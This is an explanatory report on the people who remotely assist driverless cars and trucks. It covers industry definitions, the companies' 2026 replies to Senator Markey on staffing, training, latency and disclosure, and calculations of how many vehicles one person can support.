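# The competence and accountability of remote humans who oversee autonomous systems

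## Who the remote humans are and what they are asked to do

When the software in a driverless car or truck cannot determine how to proceed, a person in an operations centre, sometimes on another continent, looks through the vehicle's cameras and gives it instructions. A few of these people can also steer the vehicle remotely. Companies call them agents, specialists, operators or, at the robotaxi firm Zoox, "TeleGuidance tacticians". The general term *remote overseer* covers anyone who backs up an autonomous system from a distance. The vehicles' safety depends partly on how well these people do their work, and it is often unclear who is accountable for their mistakes.

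On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about this work to companies that run or test driverless vehicles. Seven replied, and they disagree even on what the job resembles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likened the specialists who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Ryan McNamara, head of operations at Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. He wrote that Waymo's agents do not watch any vehicle continuously and respond only when one sends a question.

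### One request, step by step

According to McNamara's letter, an ordinary request at Waymo begins when a car encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle with no obvious way round it. The automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive the car) sends a question and a view of the scene to the operations centre. The car may slow or stop while it waits, or it may keep driving, since the system sends some questions even when it could confidently proceed without an answer.

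Waymo's software then matches the question with an available agent who holds the certificate for that type of request. Each type has its own tools and its own test. The agent looks at the situation and enters an answer or suggests a path. The automated driving system uses or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to the "work assignment pool" to wait for a question from another car. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean. A more senior team in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police.

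According to McNamara, the system resolves its own question before the agent replies in the vast majority of cases. This probably eases the agents' workload. But the human answers that change a car's behaviour probably come from the harder situations, so the average difficulty of all requests is a poor guide to the difficulty of those that affect the car.

When a car from Motional, another robotaxi developer, encounters a problem such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops safely and sends the agent a proposed plan along with the context. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round a blocked area, Samuel Wempe wrote for Motional. Reviewing a proposal already on the screen is a different mental task from answering an open question.

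### Assistance, driving and monitoring

The usual definitions come from SAE International, an engineering association best known for its six levels of driving automation. At Level 4, the level that robotaxi companies claim, the system drives within set limits of place and conditions and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without anyone's help. SAE International and the standards body ISO jointly revised the document that contains the levels so that the whole industry would use the same terms, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

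The definitions depend on the idea of the dynamic driving task, the engineering term for all the real-time work of driving, including steering, braking, watching the road, recognising objects and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines *remote assistance* as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a person elsewhere, so that a driverless vehicle can continue when it meets a situation it cannot manage. For example, if a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, a remote assistant may see through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instruct the car to proceed. The assistant may also give the car a new path round unannounced roadworks.

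*Remote driving* means that a person elsewhere performs part or all of the driving task in real time and has the authority to overrule the automated system's steering and speed. For example, when a campus delivery vehicle breaks down and parks itself at the roadside, a remote driver brings it back to its yard. Many people call this teleoperation, but SAE International avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently.

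*Continuous monitoring* is harder to define. J3016 defines several kinds of monitoring but no separate job of remote monitor. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2023) defines remote monitoring as "continual oversight" of one or more vehicles from beyond line of sight. A comparison that SAE International uses for drivers shows how monitoring differs from assistance: a person who becomes aware of a ringing telephone was not necessarily monitoring it. Remote assistants at Waymo wait for a request. At Zoox, one team both monitors the fleet and answers requests, though Christopher Nalevanko, writing for Zoox, wrote that its members are outside the control loop until a request arrives. A person can do more than one of these jobs in a single shift, and a job title is weak evidence of which one they are doing.

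The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group within SAE's family of organisations, added detail two years after the revision. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) sets out a three-step process: the vehicle collects data, a trigger occurs, and the assistant responds. It also lists examples of triggers, the events that should prompt a request, and of data that the vehicle might send. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes the best practice's worked example, in which construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the car may not normally drive. The assistant confirms that the car may use the shoulder, and the car follows the markings.

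The consortium holds that remote assistance is not safety-critical. Assistants have no duty to notice danger and step in, and the vehicle keeps full responsibility for driving safely. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, welcomed that clarification but told AutoVision News that the arrangement could fail because a car might be "driving confused without realizing it" and never request help. The industry also played a large part in setting the definitions. Aurora "led the charge" for them, in Interiano's words, and now reports that its own practice conforms to them.

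### Where advice ends and driving begins

SAE International lists recognising objects and planning manoeuvres as parts of the dynamic driving task, so a remote assistant may perform some of that task without touching a control. An assistant who reports an empty bag has recognised an object, and one who draws a path round roadworks has planned a manoeuvre. SAE still counts both as assistance because, in its view, the automated system performs the complete task even when it has help. A taxonomy that speakers showed at a European symposium, in EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), has a similar tension. It assigns "tactical functions" to the remote assistant and the dynamic driving task to the system, although SAE's J3016 includes tactical functions in that task.

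Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that Waymo's remote assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", because someone who tells the car the colour of a traffic light has completed part of the driving task. He is not persuaded by Waymo's description of human advice as just one additional input, since an accelerator pedal is also just one input among many to a modern car's computer. He suggests that during a request, which lasts a few tens of seconds, a Waymo car might properly count as Level 2, the level at which a human must supervise.

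Under SAE International's standard, a person who merely creates conditions that the system takes into account is not a remote driver. The standard's example is a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign. This wording gives the companies a decent case that their remote assistants are not remote drivers. But a police officer does not work for the robotaxi company, and no company plans its service around the officer being there to answer. SAE International also describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", so the standard cannot determine who needs a licence, or which country's rules apply to an assistant in Manila whose answer moves a car in Phoenix.

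Koopman is right about the influence remote humans have. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a case in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody steered the car remotely. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, assistants can approve choices that take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", as Nicole DuPuis wrote for the company.

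Some tools fall on the boundary between remote assistance and remote driving. Tesla's remote operators can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, take direct control at up to 10 miles per hour, Karen Steakley wrote for Tesla. Taking direct control is remote driving by any definition. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) proposes starting from the situations that the automated system cannot handle alone within its intended area, and choosing assistance or driving according to what those situations require.

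Other standard-setters draw the line between monitoring and remote driving differently. BSI counts a person who watches the road from afar, ready to make an immediate safety-critical intervention, as driving remotely even before they touch the controls. Under J3016's 2021 wording, the same person might count as a monitor. At the United Nations, where governments negotiate vehicle rules, the working group on automated driving failed to agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A later proposal, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would treat the two terms as synonyms.

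### Delay, refusal and stopping

*Latency* is the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and person, excluding the time the person takes to think. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and compares the connection's speed to the blink of an eye.

Such delays would matter a good deal to a remote driver. At 30 miles per hour a car covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the driver would see the road as it was 3.4 metres back. With the same delay on the return, the car would travel about 6.7 metres before a braking command reached it, even if the driver reacted instantly. This is why ISO's (2025) standard on remote support for low-speed automated vehicles includes latency requirements. In remote assistance, the half-second of signal delay is a small part of an exchange that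 lasts seconds. The comparison to the blink of an eye is slightly misleading because most of the delay comes from waiting for an agent and then for the agent to look and decide, and the street can change in the meantime.

The companies address that problem with the *vehicle-side check*, the automated driving system's ability to reject advice it assesses as unsafe. In one Waymo video that McNamara cites, the car holds back from a suggested route because it has detected a cyclist about to enter it. Not every remote operation has such a check. *In use safety monitoring requirements for remote operation*, from the British transport laboratory TRL, notes that final authority may lie with the person or the vehicle, or be split between them.

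The vehicle's check on remote guidance is strongest when the vehicle can measure the danger itself, as with a cyclist in its path, and weaker when it has requested help because it could not interpret the scene. If it cannot detect whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about them. Zoox's assurance that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality" can therefore hold only to the extent that the robotaxi perceives the scene correctly.

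When neither the system nor the assistant can resolve a situation, the vehicle seeks a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder or park, but SAE's J3016 also allows it to stop in its current path, in a live lane, so some risk can remain. Every company that wrote to Markey about lost connections described some version of this fallback, and several concluded that their vehicles are safe without the remote staff. *Remote intervention* (DGITM, 2024), from the French transport ministry, sets a sensible test for such claims by requiring a system that relies on remote intervention to operate safely to include that intervention in its safety demonstration.

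### The same work behind other machines

Trucks are more dangerous when something goes wrong because of their weight and speed. Aurora's specialists respond when a truck sends a request, for example at an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Military drone crews are the oldest large group of remote overseers, and many of them fly the aircraft directly. People are also on call to help small pavement delivery robots that get stuck at a kerb, and rescuing SAE's campus delivery vehicle wirelessly is much the same job.

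Humanoid robots have created a related occupation. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who trains the machines and can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. He is closer to a data labeller than to a remote assistant, although guiding a robot through a task takes skill similar to remote driving. Because such work is done over a network, an employer can in principle locate it in any country with a good connection. About half of Waymo's remote assistants already work in the Philippines.

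### Competence and accountability

A competent remote overseer knows the rules and the machine, can read a scene through cameras, and is fit for duty, which means sober, rested and attentive. The person also needs enough time and information. Employers find the personal qualities easiest to document, and the letters to Markey repeatedly cite driving licences, drug tests and training courses. Time and information depend on the design of the job. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and by handling time, the time a person spends on one request, and improving one can worsen the other. Even an expert cannot handle a request competently with a poor view of a school bus and a few seconds to judge it. Shared guidance is new. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, which covers training, qualification and assessment, appeared only in August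 2026.

Accountability means that a named person or body must explain what happened, can be sanctioned for it, and must repair the harm. The companies have arrangements for explanation, at least internally. Aurora, for example, links each recorded session to the specialist's user ID. Sanctions also exist, and they fall on the worker. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, and May Mobility dismisses assistants whose errors persist or are severe enough. The letters do not cover who would compensate an injured person if an assistant's answer contributed to a crash, though Markey did not ask. When an outside vendor employs the assistant, as in Waymo's Philippine centres, blame can pass to one more party. Koopman also objects to assigning responsibility to the car itself. A Waymo help page stated that the car "is responsible for its own driving at all times", but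 he points out that a car is not a legal person and cannot be responsible for anything.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Companies have disclosed their procedures, mostly under political pressure and without error rates. Engineers have calculated how many vehicles one person could support. Psychologists have run experiments on steering over a delayed link, on long periods of waiting, and on how readily people accept a machine's proposal. Investigators have reconstructed a few incidents in detail. The record is longer for drone crews, content moderators and data labellers, whose work partly resembles remote assistance. Statutes and court cases also cover who may do such work and who pays when it goes wrong.

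Most experiments study remote driving, with a participant at a wheel or joystick and a video feed, but most companies with driverless vehicles on public roads say that they use remote assistance. Of the seven that answered Markey, only Tesla reported that its staff may take direct control. Results on steering under delay are weak evidence of how well a person can answer yes or no about an unfamiliar street within a few seconds, then do the same for a street in a different city. The most useful figures would be how often assistants answer wrongly and how often the vehicle-side check catches the error. Waymo logs every interaction and audits samples of them, so it should be able to estimate both, but it has published neither.

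## What the companies have disclosed about their remote staff

Most of what the public knows about the remote staff of American driverless-vehicle companies comes from one exchange of letters. On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions about the staff's powers, workplaces, licences, training and hours, the delay on the connection, and how often people step in. He asked for an account of every crash or near-miss that a remote assistant had contributed to, and for copies of the companies' internal rules. According to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), he also warned that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles".

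The following day Markey questioned Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. Peña revealed that some of Waymo's assistants work overseas, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) recounted. On 17 February Representative Carter asked the US Department of Transportation to investigate the Philippine staff, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

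Aurora and Waymo replied to Markey on 17 February, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox on 3 March, and Tesla on 26 March. Lawyers or policy staff signed six of the seven letters; only McNamara, at Waymo, runs the operations he described. Some replies go through the questions one by one, while those from Motional, Nuro and Zoox are short essays that skip several. Wempe wrote that Motional does not use "Remote Assistance Operators", Markey's term, but described agents who do the same work under the name Remote Vehicle Assistance. Markey's staff followed up on some of the gaps in writing and published the results on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

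### Seven companies side by side

The table compares the letters from Interiano and his counterparts. "Follow-up" marks details that Markey's staff obtained later and put in their report. "Undisclosed" means that neither the letter nor the report contains the information.

| | Aurora | May Mobility | Motional | Nuro | Tesla | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Las Vegas | US; cities undisclosed | Austin; Palo Alto | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | US; cities undisclosed |
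| Employer | Aurora | May Mobility | Undisclosed; apparently Motional | Apparently Nuro | Tesla | Vendors in the Philippines; undisclosed in the US | Undisclosed; apparently Zoox |
| Licence required | US | US | US, with a few exceptions for disability (follow-up) | US | US, held for at least 3 years | Local: Philippine for staff there | US (follow-up) |
| Training | Coursework, shadowing, practice, assessment; length undisclosed | "Multi-day" course, simulation, certification, supervised live work; total length undisclosed | About 60 days | Undisclosed beyond "structured" programmes | Classroom, behind the wheel, simulation; length undisclosed | Certificate for each task; retraining every 6 months; initial length undisclosed | Meets California's rules; length undisclosed |
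| Shift and breaks | 12 hours; lunch and other breaks, lengths undisclosed | 7 hours 45 minutes; 10 minutes per 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 7.5 hours of active work; two 15-minute breaks, 30 for lunch | 9 hours; breaks on request, schedule undisclosed | Length undisclosed; "regular" breaks |
| Drug testing | Before hiring; on suspicion | Undisclosed; questionnaire on sobriety before each shift | On signs of impairment | Regular | Before hiring; random; on suspicion; after accidents | Before hiring; on suspicion; random, 45% of staff each quarter | Before hiring |
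| One-way latency | Undisclosed | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 (follow-up) | 300 ms to the agent, 80 back (follow-up) | 200 ms (follow-up) | Undisclosed | 150 ms in the US, 250 abroad | Worst case 333 ms (follow-up); average undisclosed |
| Authority to drive | No | No | No | No | Yes, up to 10 mph | No; 2 mph tool for clearing a lane, used only in training | No |

Owens, Nuro's chief legal and policy officer, wrote that all the assistants who supervise vehicles in the United States work there. His statement does not cover who would assist a Nuro vehicle in another country.

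The latency figures are not directly comparable. Waymo gave a median, May Mobility gave a typical range, and Motional gave a separate number for each direction, with the slower direction presumably carrying the video. Markey also asked how long it takes a person to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, but no company gave a number. McNamara came closest with his average of some seconds for the whole exchange, but the wait for a free person could be much longer on a busy night.

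Markey's office saw serious risk in how widely the companies' average delays varied, and cited research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledged that no research or federal standard identifies what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

Markey's argument about whether distance causes delay is stronger than McNamara's. McNamara argued that physical distance matters much less than the layout of the network, and pointed out that Waymo's two American centres have equal latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. But light takes about 60 milliseconds to travel the roughly 12,000 kilometres between Arizona and the Philippines in optical fibre, so distance alone probably explains more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds.

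### Waymo's staff in detail

Waymo disclosed more about its workforce than the other companies, probably because Peña's testimony had left it with the most to explain. Waymo said that in February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. McNamara's letter gives both numbers needed for a rough estimate, although he listed the ratio of operators to vehicles among the secrets he could not share.

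The total workforce must be much larger than 70. Filling 70 seats around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and training. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, in two cities that McNamara did not name. Vendors oversee them, under what he called direct Waymo supervision. The vendors' supervisors help agents in real time and check the quality of their work together with Waymo's programme managers. He did not explain who decides when a vendor's supervisor and a Waymo manager disagree about whether an answer was wrong.

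A Philippine agent needs a driving licence that the country's Land Transportation Office recognises, a clean driving record, and English at level B2, the fourth of six levels on the common European scale. All Waymo applicants, in either country, must have five years without violations and pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Every three months Waymo randomly tests 45 per cent of its agents for drugs and alcohol. If each quarter's draw is independent, an agent has about a nine in ten chance of being tested at least once in a year.

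Markey's office objected most strongly to Waymo's use of assistants without US driving licences, which his staff called an "unprecedented safety risk". Waymo is the only one of the seven companies where a substantial share of assistants hold no US licence. McNamara answered that Waymo trains these assistants on local road rules even though they never drive the cars.

Markey's objection has some merit, because a US licence shows that its holder once passed a test of American road rules. It also lets an employer check the person's US driving record, the reason Interiano gave for Aurora's requirement. But each state issues its own licences, and a Michigan licence is weak evidence that someone knows the rules in Arizona. Licence tests also do not measure the skill the job requires, which is judging an unfamiliar scene through cameras. Waymo's certification tests may measure it, but the company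 has not published their content or the pass rate.

New agents attend lectures on what the automated driving system can do, watch experienced colleagues, and practise in a simulator that replays real events. They then work on the live tools under supervision before an instructor evaluates them. The software lets agents open only the tools they are certified to use, and all agents must recertify every six months. Waymo judges their performance by correctness and handling time, and team leads hold monthly coaching sessions based on a sample of each agent's cases. McNamara did not explain how reviewers decide whether an answer was correct. This may be obvious in many cases, but whether a car could safely have used a shoulder is a matter of judgement, and reviewers who know how the event ended have an advantage over the agent.

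Agents work nine-hour shifts, some of them overnight. A tired agent may log out at any time, and the software immediately stops assigning them work. Whether agents do this depends on how many colleagues are available to take over and how supervisors regard those who log out often. The letter contains nothing on either point.

The most senior group, the Event Response Team, works only in the United States. Its members handle collisions and contact with the police, deal with riders after an incident, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require. When a car detects a possible collision, an alert should reach a person in about 100 milliseconds, although the car should pull over whether or not a person confirms the collision. Staff in the United States therefore handle the emergencies, but they act mainly after something has gone wrong, while an agent who suggests a path round an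 obstacle influences what the car does next. Even a simple question to an agent can prove dangerous, as with the school bus in Austin.

### Hours, training and the power to drive

Of the seven companies, only Tesla allows its operators to drive a vehicle remotely. They can take over only when it is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the software then caps its speed at 10 miles per hour. The software also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition before it accepts a command. Remote driving is meant to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field crew or the emergency services. It is far less dangerous at these speeds than in traffic, and a car stuck across a junction is also a hazard. But delay matters most when operators drive remotely, and Tesla gave no latency figure.

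Working hours differ more than anything else in the letters. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, four days one week and three the next, for an average of 42 hours a week. They must leave their workstations during breaks, but Interiano did not say how many breaks they get. May Mobility gives its assistants lunch and a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work a day. Aurora has both the longer shifts and the more dangerous vehicles, since it runs heavy trucks on freeways while May Mobility runs low-speed shuttles. Aurora has a fatigue management programme that gives time off to staff who report fatigue and promises not to retaliate against them. Neither company offered evidence that its schedule keeps people alert.

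The companies also differ in how they treat tired workers. DuPuis wrote that May Mobility removes a fatigued assistant from duty without disciplining them. Tesla lets operators stop if they report symptoms of fatigue, but if it finds an operator drowsy on the job, it removes them from remote duties immediately and may dismiss them. Tesla's rule could work well if operators report fatigue early, but it could also encourage those who are already struggling with fatigue to hide it.

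Motional's training lasts about 60 days and combines classroom teaching, practice on a closed course and supervised work. No other company disclosed the length of its full training, so the letters offer no basis for comparison. Motional's vehicles typically run with a person on board, according to Markey's office, and that person can catch a remote agent's mistake. May Mobility strongly prefers recruits with experience in autonomous vehicles and a degree in a related field. Tesla looks for people who have driven for ride-hailing services and know the local traffic laws, while Aurora has retrained some of its former commercial truck drivers. The companies evidently disagree about which background suits the work, and none of them presented results showing which is best.

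Motional and Tesla also measure performance differently. Wempe mentioned that Motional measures whether agents complete the interaction and how long they take to connect and resolve it. An agent who quickly approves a poor plan could do well on both measures. Tesla's team leads review randomly chosen cases to judge whether the operator took the correct action, which is more relevant to safety.

After an error, Waymo withdraws the agent's certificate and Tesla takes the operator off duty for coaching. Aurora first investigates how the error happened, which can lead to a change in the software or procedures. Aurora's approach best allows for the possibility that a bad camera view or a confusing screen misled the person.

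### The number nobody would give

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles request human help. Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or trip, and the proportion in which the human's input changed the vehicle's plan. Interiano replied that the frequency varies and that Aurora was confident in its approach. Wempe and Nalevanko did not address the question. Steakley skipped it and the questions on latency, crashes and internal policies, explaining in general terms that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Owens cited security, privacy and proprietary information. McNamara and DuPuis gave the fullest reasons.

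McNamara mainly argued that request rates would show competitors how quickly Waymo's engineering was advancing and how it planned to grow. This is plausible for the data Waymo keeps, sorted by city and time of day, because a rival could learn from them where the software has trouble. A single national rate of requests per mile would reveal much less. The competitive harm would also be smaller if every company had to publish its rate, although the leader might still reveal more than it learned.

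On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that they may go. From about 5 p.m. these requests far exceeded the usual volume, assistants took longer to respond, and some cars waited at junctions for a response. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

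On 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to tell the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state, how many cars had stalled, claiming confidentiality, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) voluntarily disclosed the figure in a filing to the commission, reporting 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 p.m. in the affected area, where 829 of its cars had operated for some of that time. It said it was not giving up its claim to confidentiality for similar data elsewhere.

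The filing also bears on DuPuis's argument that published numbers would not be comparable, and could mislead, because companies have no standard way to measure such things. California's regulator had already defined a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance, and Waymo was able to count its events under that definition. DuPuis is right that raw counts can mislead. Waymo pointed out that its 1,593 stops included ordinary traffic delays, that the cars resumed driving autonomously after more than 96 per cent of them, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. These limitations are a stronger reason to publish an explanation with the count than to withhold the count.

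McNamara also argued that the rate of requests per mile has fallen materially, that Waymo expects it to keep falling, and that the raw number is not material to how well the system performs. Wempe said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. This is probably real progress on obstacles, but the figures are shares of the total, so the vehicles might be requesting help just as often for other reasons.

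A company whose rate of requests per mile was falling would have something to gain from publishing it. Even with a lower rate, total requests can rise when the fleet is growing quickly. McNamara's letter cited 127 million autonomous miles, and Waymo (2026) reported a cumulative total of 270 million by 24 September 2026. Averages would also hide evenings like 20 December, when hundreds of cars met the same problem and sent requests to the same small group of people.

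Markey argued that companies should disclose how much human help their vehicles receive because the public cannot otherwise judge a claim of full autonomy. In a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, Markey (2026) granted that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard. He argued that the promise of fewer road deaths depends on an honest account of how the vehicles operate, and asked the agency to investigate.

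Markey is right that the companies should disclose how often their cars ask for help, but that rate would address only part of his concern. A cautious car asks for help more often than an overconfident one. If newspapers ranked companies by requests per mile, a company could improve its position by making its cars ask less, including in situations where they should ask. Koopman asks the better question of whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. Markey also asked how often human input changes the car's plan, and that figure would help answer Koopman's question more than the request rate would. It would separate the answers that affect the driving from the many that arrive after the car has resolved the matter itself.

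The companies were hardly more forthcoming about crashes and near-misses. Interiano answered that Aurora's specialists do not operate the truck, which leaves open whether their advice has ever contributed to an incident. McNamara and DuPuis classified the information as confidential. McNamara, DuPuis and Nalevanko also referred Markey to the collision reports that their companies file with NHTSA, and Waymo and Zoox do not ask the agency to keep the narratives secret. These reports are valuable, but they cover only collisions, so they would omit a car that passed a stopped school bus on bad advice and hit nothing.

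No company sent its internal rules either. Interiano listed the subjects that Aurora's policies cover, such as escalation and network failure, but did not give their content. McNamara wrote that Waymo's operating procedures reflect its own expertise and that releasing them would also pose a risk to national security. That objection would be sound for a manual on how to defeat the system's safeguards, but it is less convincing for a rule on when an assistant should pass a question to a supervisor.

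### The TÜV SÜD audit

Waymo's best outside evidence is an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the auditors had reviewed the training and working practices of its remote assistance programme and spent several days observing operations on site. They concluded that the programme follows the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice on remote assistance. McNamara added that they had checked cybersecurity and whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. He said that, as far as Waymo knew, it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

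An outsider who watches the work for several days can establish that the training takes place, that supervisors are present and that staff follow the written procedures. This is useful to know, and none of the other six companies reported anything similar in its letter. But the auditors measured the programme against the consortium's 2023 document, which defines remote assistance, describes how a request should proceed and, as Interiano noted, includes some guidance on training. A programme can fully conform to that document even if its assistants give wrong answers unacceptably often. Waymo's announcement does not include an error rate, the number of answers the auditors examined or a list of shortcomings.

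McNamara said the site visit was to "a" remote assistance facility, but did not specify whether it was in the United States or the Philippines. The auditors could not apply the consortium's separate document on training and human factors because it did not appear until nine months later. The Austin bus incident took place in January 2026, two months after Waymo announced that it had passed the audit.

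### What has come out since March

Waymo's count of 70 assistants on duty appears to be its latest public staffing figure, but the service has grown a good deal since February. In May the company recalled 3,791 vehicles over a software fault, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis* (2026). By mid-August it was deploying cars in 15 US cities, up from six in McNamara's letter, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If the number on duty had stayed at 70, each person would have backed up about 54 cars in May, compared with 43 in February. McNamara wrote that staffing would change with the rate of requests, so the actual number of cars per person could be higher or lower.

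In May, California's utilities commission asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, its steps to limit the effects on the service, and its messages to riders. San Diego's public transport agency protested against the company's expansion, saying that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the December power cut. The commission's staff ruled that the protest fell outside the scope of the review because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for whether the vehicles can operate safely. They approved the expansion on 14 August (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). Huneycutt's account of the review contains no figures on requests, response times or staffing.

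In its January filing, Waymo had already described two changes that directly affect its remote staff. An internal alert now warns of a sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights, and the company can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer questions. Both changes reduce the assistants' workload without adding staff. They only address power cuts, though, and the next surge in questions may have another cause.

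Bot Auto, which runs driverless trucks from Houston and was outside Markey's inquiry, announced in late August that it would use only remote assistants based in the United States. The company's reasons, according to Guthrie (2026) in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, were fluent English, familiarity with American traffic law and emergency procedure, and a reliable connection for police officers and firefighters who need to reach someone quickly. The assistants monitor operations, give officers information about the cargo and route, switch on hazard lights, and can help shut a truck down when an officer directs it. The company maintains that they do none of the driving.

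Bot Auto made its announcement after Markey's report had made overseas staff a commercial liability, and seven weeks after NHTSA had warned developers about vehicles that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*. Bot Auto's focus on roadside calls strengthens its case for domestic staff, since an assistant who talks to a police officer at a crash needs better English than one who draws a path on a screen. But the commitment covers only where the assistants work. Bot Auto did not say in either account how many assistants it has, how it trains them or how long they work.

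### Procedures without results

The letters describe courses, tests, breaks and supervisors, but not how often assistants are wrong. The closest they come to reporting a result is Wempe's statement that Motional has had no crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a causal or contributory role. The strength of this evidence depends on how many requests Motional's agents have handled, which he did not disclose. By a standard statistical rule, if an event has never happened in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A clean record would therefore be compatible with up to one harmful answer in about 330 after 1,000 requests, or one in about 330,000 after a million. The evidence also depends on what Motional counts as a near-miss, and on whether anyone notices wrong answers that cause no trouble.

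Owens stated that Nuro has driven 1.7 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. The mileage provides a denominator for the incident count, but the record covers the whole system, and Owens did not explain who determined fault. A good record could reflect capable assistants, capable software that rarely needed them, or little exposure to difficult situations.

The companies could provide better evidence from records they already keep. Waymo could publish how many certificates it has withdrawn after mistakes. May Mobility's managers regularly search a database for sessions that an assistant could have handled better, and Tesla's team leads judge whether operators took the correct action in a random sample of cases. If the companies published the results of these reviews and the number of cases reviewed, outsiders could make a first estimate of the error rate, although each company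 would still be judging its own staff by its own standard.

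## Calculations of how many vehicles one person can back up

In February 2026, Waymo had about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. No company has published either number in usable form, but engineers can still calculate how many people a fleet would need under stated assumptions.

### Fan-out

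Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can run effectively the *fan-out*. It depends on two durations. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops paying attention to it, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to set it going again. One robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out is one divided by that share, which simplifies to:

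fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a driverless car needs 30 seconds of help every half-hour, its neglect time (how long it can run without help) is 1,770 seconds, so one person could back up 1,770 / 30 + 1 = 60 such cars. If someone has to steer the vehicle all the time, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can back up, is close to one.

Olsen and Goodrich warned against pursuing neglect time for its own sake. A designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Their experiments also showed that people often step in before the robot detects a problem, such as a dead end ahead. A remote assistant who waits for requests cannot step in this early.

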